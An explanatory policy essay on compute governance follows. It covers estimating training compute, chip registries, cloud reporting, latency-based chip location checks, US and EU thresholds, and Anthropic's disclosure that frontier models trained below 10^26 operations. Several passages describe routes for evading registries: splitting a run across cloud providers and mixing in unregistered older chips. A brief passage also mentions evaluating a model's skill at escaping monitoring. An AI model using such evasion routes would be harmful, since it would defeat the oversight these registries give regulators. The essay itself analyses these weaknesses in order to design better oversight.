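Laws measure training compute in operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. An inspector who knows the hardware can estimate the total by multiplying the number of chips, the speed of each chip, the share of that speed the run achieves, and the length of the run in seconds.

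Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose the run achieves 40% of that speed. With 20,000 chips running for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), the total is:

20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations

That is six times the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and about 60% of California's threshold of 10²⁶. The run would pass the European threshold after two weeks but would take 145 days to reach California's. If each chip cost $2 an hour to rent, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million, and one of 10²⁵ about $14 million.

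A second method uses the size of the model and the amount of training text. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 400 billion parameters and 26 trillion tokens would also need about 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations. The data centre can supply the figures for the first method, and the developer can supply those for the second. A regulator that receives both can compare the results to spot a false report.

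The count also depends on definitions. An H100 works about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, so the same 90 days could count as 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and cross California's threshold, even though the model would not be twice as capable. California includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total. A registry's rules should specify whether to include failed experiments and the computing used to generate synthetic training text.

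### Proposals for tracking chips and training runs

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a way to show that nobody has carried out a forbidden training run. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it was working on. The developer would keep records of its training runs, and inspectors would check that every fingerprint from a sample of chips belonged to a declared run. Inspectors could repeat small parts of a run to check that the records were genuine.

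Inspectors can check a small sample of chips. If a forbidden run used 20,000 of a country's million chips, a random sample of 150 would have a 95% chance of including at least one chip from that run. But inspectors can only sample chips they know about, so Shavit's scheme needs a nearly complete chip registry.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists an international chip registry among several ways to make AI development visible, along with reports from cloud providers and developers, and monitoring that protects customers' privacy. It treats enforcement separately, with measures such as physical limits on how many chips can be networked together. A founder can build a registry without enforcement measures, but then someone else has to act on the information it collects.

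*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) proposes that cloud providers verify large customers' identities, keep records of their use and help enforce the rules. Providers already know how many chips a customer rents and for how long, because they bill for it. But if a customer split the example run equally between two providers, each would see only 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations, and calculating the total would require both providers' records.

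Developers may also be able to spread one run across many small sites. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), this wastes computing power, so the run needs more chips in total, which makes it hard to evade a registry that covers most of the world's chips. But newer methods let a run combine different types of chip, so a company could use registered chips for part of it and add older, unregistered ones to pass a threshold unnoticed.

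The same paper discusses chips that report their location. A trusted server can send a chip a signal and time its reply. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be much more than 1,000 kilometres away, because signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second. If many chips stopped replying at once, the authorities would know something was wrong. They still couldn't use this method to track older chips that lack the feature.

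### What governments have required

| Rule or proposal | Threshold | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | Training runs above 10²⁶ operations; clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second | Reports to the government | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | Notice to the European Commission within two weeks | In force |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Incident reports, and safety frameworks from large developers | In force |
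| Chip Security Act (US) | None; covers export-controlled chips | A way to verify each chip's location | Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025 |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | 10²⁵ operations, plus a test of the company's size | Safety obligations for developers | Proposal |

The American order came closest to a registry because it covered both training runs and hardware, but it lasted less than fifteen months. The Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports from developers and identity checks on cloud companies' foreign customers, but had finished neither rule when Trump revoked the order. The threshold for reporting a cluster was also high. The 20,000 chips in the example have only a fifth of the required speed, so their owner would not have had to report the cluster, even though it could complete 10²⁶ operations in five months.

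The European rule is the closest thing to a working register of training runs. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission publishes a list of the models it believes pose systemic risk, but it doesn't receive a general inventory of chips.

State laws use compute mainly to decide whom they cover. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) explains that the laws in California, New York and Illinois focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required operators of large clusters to check who their customers were, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and later signed the narrower SB 53 (Pho, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a wider pattern in which the most demanding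 state bills failed and those close to existing industry practice became law. A proposal for a full chip registry would probably meet the same resistance.

### Why a voluntary industry registry would fall short

If the world had ten million chips like those in the example and companies voluntarily registered 90% of them, the other million could support fifty runs of the example's size at once. A military programme or a buyer of smuggled chips would be among the last to join, so even 90% coverage would give little assurance that nobody was training a dangerous model in secret.

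The companies that do join have good reason to worry about who reads their entries. A rival that learned a lab had reserved 20,000 chips for 90 days from March could use the calculation above to estimate how large the lab's next model was and when to expect it. *AI Model Registries* (2024) warns that labs may resist a registry because keeping hardware use private gives them a competitive advantage. Competition lawyers would also object if rivals exchanged such plans.

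Some cloud providers compete with their own customers. Google and Amazon, for example, rent chips to Anthropic and also build their own models. Each already knows what Anthropic rents from it, but if the cloud companies ran a registry together, Google could also see what Anthropic rented from Amazon. The member companies should therefore never see each other's entries, and no cloud company's employees should manage the records.

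A voluntary registry would work better among labs that had agreed to slow down and wanted to check on each other. They would first have to define what they were slowing. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes limiting the compute that companies spend on improving capabilities, while leaving them compute for safety work. It would count doubtful activities as capabilities work, because a company under a limit has a strong incentive to relabel its research as safety. That is a sensible default, though a lab might cut some real safety work to stay under the limit.

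### A state registry, a trustee or outside estimates

A government can compare chip makers' sales with data centres' holdings and send inspectors where the two don't match, but it can't compel foreign companies. It should base the registry on a law, which would be harder to revoke than the 2023 executive order. The agency running the registry would also need strong security, since a list of every large data centre and its customers would be valuable to spies.

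A neutral trustee could collect confidential entries and publish only totals. Labs might accept this sooner, but there are so few of them that a total can reveal what one lab is doing. If the total rose by 200,000 chips in a quarter when only one lab opened a data centre, everyone would know roughly how many chips that lab had added. The trustee could publish ranges instead of exact numbers and wait six months before releasing them, but this would make the figures less useful for spotting a sudden build-up.

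METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how well such an arrangement can work. METR examined confidential evidence on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and it could publish its broadest conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers. Like Apollo Research at OpenAI, METR had kept the right to say how the removals affected its conclusions. A registry's trustee should have the same right, but readers would still have to trust the trustee's judgement.

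Researchers don't need anyone's permission to estimate how many chips a data centre can run. They can work out its power supply from satellite images of its cooling equipment and electrical substations, then convert that into a number of chips. If each H100 and its supporting equipment need about 1.4 kilowatts, a site with 150 megawatts can run about 100,000 of them. Sales figures and company accounts provide a separate check. Epoch AI, a research institute, publishes data on both data centres and chip sales.

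Such estimates are much better for measuring a company's total computing power than a single training run. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates Anthropic's bill for computing power and related infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, or about $40 billion a year. At the rental price used above, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about a third of one per cent of that annual sum, which is too little for anyone to find in the accounts.

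Outsiders can now check their guesses about individual training runs against information from Anthropic. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that public estimates of the compute used for Claude models have typically been too high. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov describes an earlier guess that Anthropic first trained its Opus 4 models on the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s. After reading Kaplan's figures, Nesov cut this to about 25,000 and concluded that the company had probably used slower 16-bit arithmetic.

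A government registry is the best of the three for finding chips, because only a government can compel unwilling parties to report. Outside estimates can show whether its totals are plausible. A trustee is worth setting up in the meantime for labs that want to reassure each other, and it could test the forms and definitions a government would later need.

### When powerful models need less compute

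Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the post on 4 December 2026. It states that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. backslashN cites a clarification that this figure covers reinforcement learning as well as the first stage of training. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms for this efficiency and argues that training compute is no longer a good enough guide to what a model can do.

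This is a serious problem for any register of training runs that starts at 10²⁶. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it called that threshold an acceptable starting point but warned that some powerful models might fall below it. Several of its own models have since fallen below it. A company with one model above the threshold still counts as a frontier developer in California, but the duties that apply to each frontier model may not cover the company's models below the threshold.

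backslashN called the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would make advances in algorithms public, on the assumption that governments monitored every cluster big enough to exploit them. If smaller clusters are enough, secret projects become easier and a pause can't safely last as long.

Nesov replied that Kaplan's statement applies to most models, not all, so Anthropic's largest may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Nesov also guessed that matching one of those models would still take about 10²⁶ operations, even with the improvements of 2026. If so, the threshold still barely covers the largest models, and further progress would soon let developers match them with less compute than the threshold.

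#### Registering hardware

A government can register chips without knowing how many operations a run used. A registry would still identify the companies most able to advance the frontier, since they can combine the best algorithms with the most chips. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Hardware registration is much less useful for stopping others from catching up. Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 20,000 chips today would take about 740 after three years. To avoid missing anyone repeating today's frontier work, a registry would then have to include small clusters, which would mean tracking thousands of ordinary businesses.

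#### Lowering the threshold

At the same rate of progress, lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would make up for about two years of better algorithms. The threshold would then have to fall again, so the law should let a regulator change it without new legislation.

A lower threshold also covers more companies. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November that a 10²⁵ cutoff would burden smaller developers and was about 100 times below the leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Kaplan's figures, published four days later, weaken his second point because some frontier models were less than ten times above the cutoff.

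The first point depends on what else the law requires. Anthropic (2026) would apply its proposed obligations only to developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. That would spare small companies, but it would exempt a little-known group that could pay $14 million for a run of 10²⁵ operations. A government could instead require every developer above the threshold to file a short form giving its name, chip count and dates, and require expensive tests only from the larger companies. The form would take a day to complete, so Sacks's objection would be much weaker.

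Anthropic's position shows that compute and capability thresholds can go together. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for mandatory outside testing of models above a compute threshold, and the company's framework says a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later.

#### Using capabilities as the trigger

A capability trigger would require a developer to register a model that could, for example, help a beginner make a biological weapon, however little compute was used to train it. The European Commission can already designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations on grounds such as its abilities or number of users. The drawback is that a developer may learn of a dangerous ability only after weeks of training, whereas it can calculate a run's compute before the run starts.

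OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which developers can track during training. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text in the first stage of training, so a lower loss generally means a stronger model. But reinforcement learning can later improve a model without changing its pretraining loss. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capabilities index. If registration depended on loss alone, labs could stay within the limit and do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns could add safety risks.

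Kaplan would instead have independent evaluators inside the labs test a model's final abilities and its skill at escaping monitoring, and measure the share of AI research that AI itself performs. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already gives Anthropic's own figures on that share and on how the company divides its compute. Kaplan's measures would catch efficient models that a compute threshold misses. But they work only at labs that admit evaluators, so a government would still need hardware records to find the labs that don't.

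California may soon have a chance to revise its trigger. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked the state to strengthen it after the Hugging Face breach (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) lists which companies to cover among the choices the state faces in carrying out the law. California could keep a compute threshold for early notice and add a dangerous-capability test, requiring developers to register any model that exceeds the threshold or fails the test.
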